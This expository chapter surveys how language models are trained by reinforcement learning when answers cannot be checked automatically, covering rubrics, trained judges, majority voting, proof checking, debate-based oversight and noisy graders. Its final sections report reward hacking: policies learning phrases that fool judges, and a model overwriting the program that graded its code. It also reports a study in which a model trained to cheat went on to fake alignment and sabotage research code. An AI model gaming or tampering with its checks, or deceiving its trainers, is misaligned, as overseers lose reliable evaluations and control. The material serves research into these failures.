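One published rubric concerns a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The standard formula gives a dose of 780 mEq of sodium bicarbonate, but correcting the acidity too quickly is risky, so the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq in the first four hours. The rubric's seven criteria have a total weight of 5.3. An answer that applies the formula and uses the patient's data correctly, but recommends the full 780 mEq, would earn 1.7 of the 5.3, or 0.32. An answer that recommends 150 mEq and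 explains the danger of overcorrection, but shows no calculation, would earn 2.6, or 0.49. The safer answer scores higher, but the dangerous one still gets about a third of the marks, which can happen whenever a rubric adds up partial scores.

To test the method, Gunjal and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 medical prompts. They evaluated it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. For the rubric rows below, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating out of ten, which worked better overall than adding up separate verdicts on each criterion.

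| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric written without a reference answer adds about eight points (32.0% against 23.9%). Letting the rubric's writer see a reference answer adds almost four more, so part of the method's success comes from expert knowledge already supplied in that answer.

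The test also favours rubrics, because HealthBench consists of rubrics. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini both graded the training answers and marked the test. The relative gain from using rubrics instead of the judge's unaided rating in these experiments was up to 31% on HealthBench but 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

A model that writes rubrics can also copy mistakes from the prompt. One chemistry question in the training data is about "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of emulsifiers, and its rubric requires an explanation of how immulcifiers affect solubility.

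Training on a fixed rubric stops helping after a while. When Motwani and colleagues trained models to write stories using a single criterion, such as plot coherence, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined. Their method, Rubric Curriculum RL, adds a new criterion every 100 steps. The newest criterion counts for half the reward, and the older ones share the other half. For each criterion, a judge compares the group's rollouts in pairs, and each rollout's reward is the share of the others it beats. The judge is a frozen copy of the policy from before training, so the method doesn't need a stronger model.

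Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. The model was a version of Qwen3-4B. All three annotators agreed on 70.8% of comparisons. If each had independently chosen the trained model's story 70.5% of the time, all three would have agreed on only 38%, so they were responding to real differences between the stories.

The annotators compared the trained model only with the original, so the evidence that the new method beats a fixed rubric comes from AI judges. On the benchmark FictionBench, GPT-5.2 preferred the model trained on a fixed rubric to the original in 57.5% of comparisons. Judging answers in pairs raised this to 69.6%, and also adding criteria gradually raised it to 73.9%. On HealthBench, most of the gain over the fixed rubric came from adding criteria gradually. The score improved by 8.3% with a fixed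 rubric, 13.4% with gradual criteria, and 14.6% with both gradual criteria and pairwise judging. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can score an answer on its own when the criterion is concrete, such as whether it lists a treatment's side effects, but needs to compare answers when the criterion is a matter of taste.

Rubrics can also supplement checkable rewards. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which using checkable rewards for closed questions and rubrics for open ones gave better results than using either alone.

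### Training a model to be the judge

In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) train a language model to judge answers instead of using written criteria. In the first stage of their method, RLLM, the policy (Qwen3-1.7B) answers each of a set of hard mathematics problems 16 times, and a larger model labels every answer right or wrong. A 32-billion-parameter judge then learns by reinforcement to reproduce those labels, with a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This makes judging itself a gradable task. In the second stage, the policy trains on 3,000 problems whose answers a rule-based checker can't verify, and the judge supplies the rewards.

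The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics competitions:

| Grader during training | Sees reference answers? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | – | 35.2% |
| Best of three reward models that output only a number | No | 36.1% |
| The original policy as judge | No | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-32B without training as a judge | No | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-32B trained as a judge | No | 43.4% |
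| Rule-based checker | Yes | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-32B trained as a judge | Yes | 43.2% |

The judge worked as well without reference answers as with them. The comparison with the rule-based checker is unfair because the team chose problems that such checkers can't handle. On problems they can handle, the difference was much smaller. The checker reached 39.6% with reference answers, and the judge reached 41.2% without them.

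A judge has to suit the policy it grades. Judges trained on answers from other models produced policies that scored 41.1% and 40.4%, slightly worse than the policy trained with an untrained judge. It also helps if the judge is much stronger than the policy. Training the 1.7-billion-parameter model to judge its own answers lowered the result from 38.8% to 37.8%. Differences of a point or two could be due to chance, since each competition has only a few dozen problems.

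The team could check the judge's grades on mathematics problems against the right answers, but grades on essays can't be checked this way. When Qwen3-1.7B trained on open-ended requests by comparing its own answers in pairs, its length-corrected win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark rose from 37.5% to 43.9%. However, GPT-4o picked the winners, so the result shows that training on one model's preferences produced answers that another model preferred, and the two models may share biases.

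### Contests between rollouts

Judges can also help on tasks that have a checker, when the checker gives every rollout in a group the same score. In *Reasoning Arena*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) keep the checker's rewards for groups with mixed scores and send only groups with identical scores to a judge. The judge reads the reasoning in two rollouts and picks the better one or declares a tie.

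Comparing every pair in a group of eight takes 28 calls to the judge. To save calls, each new rollout faces only the best, the worst and the middle rollout so far, which takes 18. The rollouts then have different opponents, so their win rates aren't comparable. The team instead estimates a strength $\beta$ for each rollout with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank players from incomplete results:

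$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

For example, if one rollout's strength exceeds another's by 1, it should win 73% of the time. Finally, the method rescales the strengths so that the best rollout earns 1 and the worst 0.

Zhou and colleagues trained Ministral-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, and averaged its scores on six benchmarks of mathematics, science and code:

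| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Checker alone | 46.3 |
| Judge rates each rollout separately, all groups | 47.3 |
| Tournament, all groups | 51.6 |
| Checker, with separate ratings for zero-variance groups | 51.3 |
| Checker, with tournaments for zero-variance groups | 53.9 |

The combination also cut rollouts per step from 908 to 455, because the checker-only run had to discard zero-variance groups and generate replacements.

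The judge in these runs, DeepSeekMath-V2, has 685 billion parameters, more than 80 times as many as the policy. Much of the gain may therefore come from the judge's knowledge of mathematics, although smaller judges also produced large gains.

The rescaling is also risky because, unless every comparison is a tie, it gives one rollout the full reward and another none, even if they are almost equally good. If every answer in a group is wrong, training reinforces the one the judge ranks highest. That helps if the judge ranks answers higher when their reasoning leads towards a solution. In the team's examples, it ranked attempts that worked through small cases above unsupported guesses.

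### Letting the rollouts vote

Majority voting treats the most common answer in a group of rollouts as correct and rewards the rollouts that gave it, so it needs neither a judge nor a reference answer.

In the multiplication example, four of the eight rollouts answered 398, two answered 418 and two gave the right answer, 408. A vote would choose 398. The four rollouts with that answer would have an advantage of +1, and the others, including the two correct ones, would have −1. At the next step, 398 would be more common. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, on a single prompt, this kind of training drives the probability of the most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is right.

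Voting has changed which answers a model prefers, though by that argument it could only make the model more confident in the answers it already preferred. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a run that raised the accuracy of a model's majority answers on the MATH-500 benchmark from 66.4% to 85.2%, so many majority answers must have changed from wrong to right.

Their explanation is that all the prompts in a training batch update the same weights. With batches of the usual size, more than 99% of the change in the model's answers to a prompt comes from the other prompts. Correct labels push the weights in a shared direction, so their effect grows in proportion to the number of prompts. Wrong labels push in unrelated directions, so their effect grows only with the square root of that number. Using four times as many prompts therefore quadruples the useful part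 of the update but only doubles the effect of the wrong labels.

Wilson and colleagues checked this on a batch of 256 prompts. The majority answer was wrong on 76, but the update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of those. They also prove that flipping each right-or-wrong label at random with probability $\varepsilon$ shrinks the expected update to $1 - 2\varepsilon$ of its size without changing its direction, so flipping 30% of labels leaves 40% of the update. When they instead flipped the same share of labels by a rule that targeted long correct answers and short wrong ones, the update lost its original direction. A majority vote can therefore be wrong often and still be useful for training, provided that it isn't wrong in the same way on many prompts.

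Long training tends to create such shared errors. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) argues that any parameter that moves all answers the same way, for instance towards a particular number, is rewarded on every problem at once, while what the model learns about one problem is rewarded only on that problem. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw models end up giving the same final answer to whole batches of different problems. By then every rollout agrees with the majority and earns the full reward of 1, so the policy can learn nothing more from the rewards.

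Several other teams report the same collapse:

- In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the 2025 AIME problems until nearly all its rollouts agreed, and its accuracy fell to zero.
- In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only a model specialised in mathematics stayed stable through long training with majority votes.
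- *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) traces the collapse to wrong votes, since training became stable when the researchers removed them. But finding the wrong votes requires the true answers.

Stopping training early avoids the worst of the collapse. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, training on majority-vote answers raised Qwen2.5-7B's average over nine benchmarks from 29.5 to 41.4, compared with 43.9 for training on true answers. This comparison favors voting, because for methods that collapsed late the team reported the best version of the model, which they identified using problems with known answers. Their own method reached 43.3. It excludes the final answer's tokens from the update, so the model can't get more reward simply by writing a common answer.

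Voting is also least reliable on hard problems, where developers most need a substitute for an answer key. According to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty.

### Proofs as grades

A proof-checking program such as Lean tests every step of a proof written in a formal language. It needs a precise statement of what to prove but no reference answer.

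*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) combines voting with proof. The most common answer in a group of rollouts becomes the candidate. An automated pipeline translates the problem and the candidate into a Lean statement and tries to prove it. If the proof succeeds, the rollouts with that answer receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0. Because the pipeline tests only the candidate, each group needs only one verification.

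A failed proof is harder to use because the candidate may be wrong, or the translation or the search for a proof may have failed. Giving every rollout zero would create a zero-variance group. JURY-RL instead penalises the majority answer and favours the more popular of the remaining answers. If the pipeline failed to prove 398 in the multiplication example, the four rollouts with that answer would have an advantage of −1 and the other four +1. Two rollouts support 408 and two support 418, so the fallback would reinforce the right answer and a wrong one equally.

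The researchers trained on 7,500 mathematics problems and averaged the results over nine benchmarks, including some for code and general knowledge:

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.0 | 29.5 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 41.4 |
| Language model as judge | 34.0 | 41.6 |
| Proof; majority vote if it fails | 28.3 | 34.2 |
| Proof; zero if it fails | 33.5 | 43.2 |
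| Proof; penalty for the majority if it fails | 35.4 | 43.9 |
| True answers | 35.6 | 43.9 |

JURY-RL nearly matched training on true answers, but two rows of the table that should be the same are not. If a rollout that agrees with the majority earns 1 whether the proof succeeds or fails, the proof has no effect, and the reward is the same as in majority voting. Yet the two rows differ by 4.4 points on one model and 7.3 on the other. This gap must come from chance or from the choice of which version of each model to report, and it is larger than JURY-RL's lead over majority voting (2.8 and 2.5 points).

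A valid Lean proof does not guarantee a correct grade, because the statement it proves may differ from the original problem. Of the answers that the pipeline accepted, 84.5% were correct, compared with 75.9% for a language-model judge. The method also works only for tasks that a person or program can state formally, which rules out essays and most advice.

### Outcomes that people cannot judge

People can at least read a story and say whether they like it. Some tasks can't be graded even that way during training, because the outcome appears years later or because the work is too difficult for human judges to evaluate.

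Delayed outcomes are a severe obstacle because training steps happen in sequence, and each one needs grades for the current policy's rollouts. If a business plan took five years to succeed or fail, 100 steps would take 500 years. A developer can use old cases whose outcomes are known, but the records don't show what would have happened if a company had followed different advice.

The alternative is to grade something available sooner. For long research tasks, Motwani and colleagues propose grading the choice of sources first, then the synthesis and finally the report, adding one stage at a time, but they have not yet tested this. Such grades would depend on experts knowing which early signs predict a good result.

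Research on *scalable oversight* is about how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews the main proposals. Iterated amplification combines answers to easier questions to produce the training signal for a hard one. In weak-to-strong supervision, a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer while a judge questions it, and in debate, two models argue for opposing answers. In experiments where the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate. Human judges often went wrong because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, which an opposing debater could have pointed out.

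Recent results on debate are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what judges believed before each debate, to separate the debate's effect from what they already knew. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In one set-up with AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance (p = 0.068). The paper also reports that the benefit for humans carries over to related topics, but its comparison provides no evidence of this (p = 1.0).

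Wilson and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of how useful such judges would be as graders. If they gave right-or-wrong verdicts and erred at random, an accuracy of 57.6% would leave 15% of the full update, and 90.4% would leave 81%. Even the human judges would then be usable with enough data. But a debater trained to win would learn which false arguments persuade the judge, so the judge's errors would no longer be random.

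*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies debate as a source of rewards. It examines whether a weaker judge labels a stronger model's answers more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy or after seeing the answer alone, and concludes that debate helps. The paper also cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability. In all four, success became less likely as the supervised system grew stronger. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that two expert models try to settle their disagreement in front of the judge instead of defending fixed sides.

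A developer can also have the model answer in a form that a person can check piece by piece. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* bases its guarantees for such checks on two rates: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Suppose these are 20% and 5%. A false claim then survives one check at most 25% of the time and five independent checks at most about 0.1% of the time. If all five checks tend to miss the same false claims, however, they may be no better than one. The developer also has to estimate both rates, which is difficult when nobody can tell which claims are false.

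### How far better judges could extend the method

Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that training strong judges is one way to extend reinforcement learning beyond easily checked tasks. Motwani and colleagues go further by improving a policy with its own original version as the judge. They argue that a model can recognise a good story more easily than it can write one. In their tests, a model choosing the best of its own stories did better when it had more to choose from, and the larger of two models gained more. The trained policy's win rate over the original also rose with model size, from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion. If this trend continues, better models will also be better judges, and the method will spread to most tasks.

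The opposing view is that training will keep favouring whatever is easiest to check, much as Wei's verifier's law predicts. Kyars writes that "the more verifiable a task, the more we can improve it" and calls writing "extremely unverifiable", which is why he dictated the first seven chapters of his book himself, though by his count a model typed the first version of about half the prose. Motwani and colleagues themselves note that the gap between open-ended and checkable tasks has widened as laboratories scale up reinforcement learning.

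One reason to expect the gap to persist is the compute that grading requires. For a group of eight rollouts, an exact-match program makes eight comparisons, which take almost no compute. Rubric Curriculum RL compares 28 pairs on up to 13 criteria, which takes up to 364 judgements by a language model. Another reason is that a stronger judge may not be available. RLLM's best results came from a judge almost 20 times the size of the policy, and a laboratory training its most capable model has no stronger one to use.

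The experiments support the optimists' view that models can learn open-ended tasks from judges, but also the sceptics' view of how efficiently they learn. They provide weaker evidence of how much the work really improves, because only the fiction study, among the open-ended results described here, used human readers. Human readers are also a limited standard. Motwani and colleagues cite a study in which agreement among creative writing experts was about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a judge that predicted one expert's verdicts exactly would still often disagree with another expert.

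## What a model learns from a faulty grader

Every grader rejects some correct answers or passes some wrong ones. The harm depends less on how often the grader errs than on whether its errors follow a pattern the policy can learn.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call a grader's error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on another feature of the question or answer, such as a format or a keyword. A policy can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones.

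### How random errors weaken the signal

Let $p$ now be the true pass rate, the probability that a rollout is really correct. Two numbers describe a pass/fail grader with random errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that it passes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it passes. The expected grade is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \text{TPR} \cdot p + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-p) = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\, p$$

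The two rates don't depend on the policy's weights, so the gradient is

$$\nabla \mathbb{E}[r] = (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\, \nabla p$$

The constant FPR drops out, leaving the gradient that a perfect grader would give, multiplied by TPR − FPR. Statisticians call this difference Youden's index, or $J$.

A grader that passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.7, so the model learns in the right direction at 70% of full strength. If the grader passes 60% of both, $J$ is zero and the grades still vary but contain no signal. If it passes 20% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones, $J$ is −0.7 and training makes the model worse. Wilson and colleagues' result on flipped labels is a special case, because flipping a share $\varepsilon$ of all labels gives a TPR of $1-\varepsilon$ and an FPR of $\varepsilon$, so $J$ is $1-2\varepsilon$.

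GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the factor somewhat, because false passes alter the spread of the grades. With groups of eight and a true pass rate of 25%, a grader that passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones leaves about 66% of the expected update.

The derivation assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. If some kinds of wrong answer pass more often than others, training can change the FPR by changing how common each kind is.

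### Does noise slow learning or limit it?

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) examines whether random grading errors affect only the speed of learning or also its end point. In the paper's idealised model of GRPO, the end point depends on the sign of $J$. If $J$ is positive, the probability of a wrong answer shrinks towards zero however noisy the grader is, provided the policy sometimes succeeds. The paper estimates that at a $J$ of 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as with an error-free grader.

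They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems while a program randomly flipped the unit tests' verdicts. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| Correct answers passed | Wrong answers passed | $J$ | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
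| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The order of the results fits the theory. The 0.9 and 0.2 grader produced 5.8 points, compared with 8.0 for the clean grader, but the runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would have caught up. The collapse at a $J$ of only −0.1 is surprisingly severe. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model may have written longer answers that hit the length limit and so scored zero, which would have pushed $J$ down further.

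At a $J$ of 0.3, passing wrong answers did more damage than rejecting correct ones. The paper presents this as support for its theory of late-stage convergence, but under that theory the grader that never rejects a correct answer should converge faster. GRPO's normalisation is a more likely explanation. For a prompt with a true pass rate of 12.8%, sampled in groups of eight, the expected update is about 25% larger when the grader wrongly rejects answers than when it wrongly passes them.

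Other experiments give conflicting results on how much noise a model can tolerate. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards on 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% noise, where $J$ is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K and found that the accuracy gap between noisy and clean rewards persisted with much more compute. However, the extra compute went into more rollouts per prompt, while the theory predicts that more training steps would close the gap.

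With a KL penalty, noise can also lower the level at which the policy settles, because a weaker signal does less to overcome the penalty. In Mroueh's idealised model of GRPO, the policy that settled near 81% under a heavy penalty settles near 58% with the 0.9 and 0.2 grader, and further training doesn't raise it.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, start from the same two rates and try to undo the damage. Their backward correction replaces the grade $r$ with

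$$\frac{r - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

For a grader that passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, the correction changes the reward for a pass to 1.14 and for a fail to −0.29. The rewards then average 1 over correct answers and 0 over wrong ones, so the expected gradient returns to full strength. But the noise grows by the same factor as the signal, and Egashira and colleagues say the correction in effect changes the learning rate. GRPO would also cancel the correction unless the algorithm applies it after normalising the rewards within each group.

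A second version, the forward correction, needs only the rate at which the grader rejects correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* reports that a small model can estimate this rate during training by rechecking about 10% of the rejections. When the researchers made a checker reject certain formats, the correction raised the average score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, the gain over an uncorrected rule was 1.2 to 2.8 points. *Noise-corrected GRPO* similarly estimates the flip rates and then removes the bias from the gradient.

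Real errors often don't fit the assumption behind these methods. Cai and colleagues give the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 because the reference answer is 1/3. It will reject that fraction every time, so a policy can avoid the error by simplifying its fractions.

### Mixed scores from a group of failures

Random errors also make it harder to identify groups that provide no useful training signal. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group are wrong and the grader passes 20% of wrong answers. The chance that it passes at least one is $1 - 0.8^8$, or 83%, so most such groups appear to contain both right and wrong answers. If it passes exactly one, GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of +2.65, the same as it would give a single correct rollout among seven wrong ones.

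If the policy never solves the prompt, these updates cancel on average. But the training dashboard will show a steady pass rate of 20% with a healthy spread, and a developer who keeps prompts with intermediate pass rates will keep this one. Turning the formula round gives a better estimate of the true pass rate:

$$p = \frac{\text{observed pass rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

An observed 20% then means a true pass rate of zero, and an observed 27% means 10%.

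Grading errors do the most harm on hard prompts. At a true pass rate of 1%, this grader passes 20.7% of rollouts, and only one in 23 of those is correct. The average reward still contains the signal, but the developer needs many more rollouts to detect it.

Methods that favour rare successes are especially vulnerable to graders that pass wrong answers. In *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, Budianu and Bejar note that MaxRL weights each success by the ratio of failures to successes. With 16 rollouts, a lone success gets a weight of 15, even if the grader was wrong to pass it.

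### Random rewards that seemed to work

If equal rates leave no signal, a coin toss should teach a model nothing. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found an apparent counterexample. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on a standard set of mathematics problems and changed only the reward:

| Reward | Which answers earned 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | Those that matched the correct answer | 29.1 |
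| Majority vote | Those that matched the original model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Wrong labels | Those that matched a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of all answers, by chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Any that put something in the answer box | 13.8 |

When answers were rewarded at random with a probability of 0.1%, 30% or 70%, the model improved by similar amounts but at different speeds. When the probability was zero, every answer got the same reward and the model didn't change. This confirms that scores must differ for a model to learn, but it is unclear how differences unrelated to correctness could help.

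The gains mostly disappeared in other model families and on newer questions. When Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models, random and other spurious rewards nearly always failed to help the Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than all the models, the rewards other than true answers changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and true answers worked clearly better.

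The researchers traced part of the effect to an existing habit that training had strengthened. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code, even though it can't run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and these were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training with spurious rewards, over 90% of its answers contained code.

Their explanation is that GRPO's clipping limits the change in a token's probability to a fraction, say 20%, of its current value. A token with a probability of 50% can therefore rise to 60%, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Over many random updates, this asymmetry could favour whatever the model already tends to do.

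Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs on the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the rest of the objective was at least 17 times larger than clipping's contribution. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. A distilled Llama model also improved, with its MATH-500 accuracy rising from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps before training became unstable.

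They argue that strong models benefit from random rewards because most of their rollouts are already correct, so the rewards misdirect less of the update. But under their formula, correct answers receive an average advantage of zero whatever the model's strength. This can explain why random rewards disturb a strong model less, but not why they improve it.

Another possible explanation is that the model had already seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B received the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and completed 54.6% of the problems word for word or nearly so, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on spurious rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Chen and colleagues present their Llama result as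 evidence against contamination, but they also report that the models behind that Llama version were contaminated too.

The starting score is also in doubt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines in several reinforcement learning papers with official or standardised evaluations and found discrepancies, including one in *Spurious Rewards*. Graphcore's review of that paper gives the two baselines as 49.4% and 64.3%. Measured from the higher one, the gain from random rewards falls from 21.4 points to 6.5 and the gain from true answers from 29.1 to 14.2, which makes true answers look more than twice as effective as random rewards. Much of the original gain may have come from the model learning to answer in the way the test expected, which a better prompt could also have achieved.

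*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The paper concludes that a prompt can draw out useful behaviour, which some random updates then reinforce.

Researchers still disagree about the mechanism, but none of the proposed explanations involves the model learning mathematics from the random rewards. This is a reason for developers to run a random-reward baseline. If the baseline does nearly as well as training with the real grader, the gain is only weak evidence that the grader works.

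### When errors follow a pattern

The multiplication example shows how the formula fails for systematic errors. Suppose the policy answers 17 × 24 correctly 25% of the time, says 398 15% of the time and gives other wrong answers 60% of the time. The grader passes 90% of correct answers, every answer of 398 and no other wrong answers. It therefore passes 20% of wrong answers, and its $J$ is 0.7, the same as before.

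At first, both 408 and 398 score above the average of 0.375, so both become more common and accuracy rises. Once the other answers have gone, 398 still earns 1, while the right answer earns only 0.9 on average, so training slowly replaces the right answer with the wrong one. The grader hasn't changed, but it now passes every remaining wrong answer. Its false positive rate has therefore risen from 20% to 100%, and its $J$ has fallen to −0.1.

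Egashira and colleagues tested such patterns on sums with decimals, where they could always compute the right answer. They added one fault at a time to a perfect grader and trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps. With the perfect grader, the reward rose from about 0.2 to 0.9.

Systematic rejections mostly delayed learning. In the most extreme case, the grader rejected every answer written in English, so it failed nearly all correct answers at the start. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, while OLMo learned to confuse the language detector. A grader whose only errors are rejections of correct answers still rewards only correct answers, so the policy has to solve the problem as well as avoid the fault. If the policy can't avoid the fault, as when the grader rejects everything in one subject, it learns nothing in that subject.

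False passes did lasting damage to training. One grader accepted any answer close enough to the right one, and by about step 50 it was passing nearly every wrong answer the policy gave. Almost every rollout then earned a reward of 1, so training stalled.

Another grader passed any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was a polite opening, the model added it and otherwise solved the sum as before. When it was the name of a programming language, the model wrote code-like text and made up the output. *Checking the Checkers* reports a final accuracy of 64.3% with the polite opening and 0.6% with the language name, compared with 85.6% with the perfect grader.

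The researchers explain the difference using a pattern's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage, under the perfect grader, of the rollouts that contain it. When a pattern is common at the start of training, accuracy levels off early if the pattern goes with better answers and collapses if it goes with worse ones. Rare patterns that go with worse answers tended to disappear before they affected accuracy.

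The grader's error rate at the start of training was a poor predictor of how well training went. The team halved the range of the grader that accepted near misses, so that it accepted them on only one side of the right answer. This grader passed fewer wrong answers at the start, but training went worse, especially for OLMo, apparently because the policy learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

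In the milder cases, using a perfect grader in one step out of ten meant that most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing the collapse required using it in every second step, and even then the policy usually kept producing the pattern alongside correct reasoning.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking results from optimising a model against a grader that makes a systematic error. Training reinforces an answer the grader wrongly passes just as it reinforces any other high-scoring answer, so a model can learn to exploit the error without intending to cheat.

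A model can learn to exploit a fault in its grader even if it rarely does so at first. Suppose that one rollout in 1,000 exploits the fault by chance, on prompts that the policy can't solve honestly. When an exploit appears in a group of eight rollouts, it will usually be the only one that passes, so it will receive the maximum advantage. Each time this happens, training would make the exploit more common. Even without that increase, a run with as many rollouts as R1-Zero's 5.3 million would sample it about 5,300 times.

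When a grader is faulty, reward typically rises while accuracy falls. Verma describes a run in which this went on for 1,302 steps. Someone who watched only the reward would have thought it the best run of the project. When this happens, Verma advises looking first at the reward's components and then auditing what the model does.

Judge models are particularly vulnerable because short stock phrases can lead some of them to pass an answer with no content. *Checking the Checkers* reports a run in which 94% of the policy's outputs became one such phrase. With another judge, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Policies also exploit reward models that grade individual steps.

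Graders that are programs can also be hacked, particularly when the policy can alter them. In one experiment from the same survey, a small model, Phi-4-mini, could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. It eventually did so in 99.9% of rollouts and solved 1.2% of the problems. In this set-up, the policy often tried to hack the grader early on, failed and stopped, then tried again later and succeeded, most readily when rewards for honest solutions were scarce. To counter this, the researchers measured a direction in the model's activations that tracked the shortcut, and reduced the advantage of rollouts that scored high on it. The share of problems solved rose to 12.0%, but the hacking rate fell only to 24.9%.

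A model can also learn to hack from the example solutions it is trained on before reinforcement learning. Another team trained six models on examples of which only 1.2% contained hacking. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Filtering the examples by true correctness instead of the grader's score removed the hacking learned from them.

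Models do not always exploit a grader that looks exploitable. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models on programming problems whose original tests were too weak. The weak tests raised the training reward by about 8 points but hardly affected accuracy on new problems, and the share of wrong programs among those that passed did not grow. In these runs, the policy apparently never found a general way to produce bugs that the tests missed. Close to half of the extra reward still went to programs with real bugs, concentrated in a few tasks. According to *Checking the Checkers*, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the false passes.

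A faulty grader may also affect how a model behaves beyond the task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement on coding environments from Anthropic's production work. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It pretended to share its trainers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage research code, including code for the study itself.

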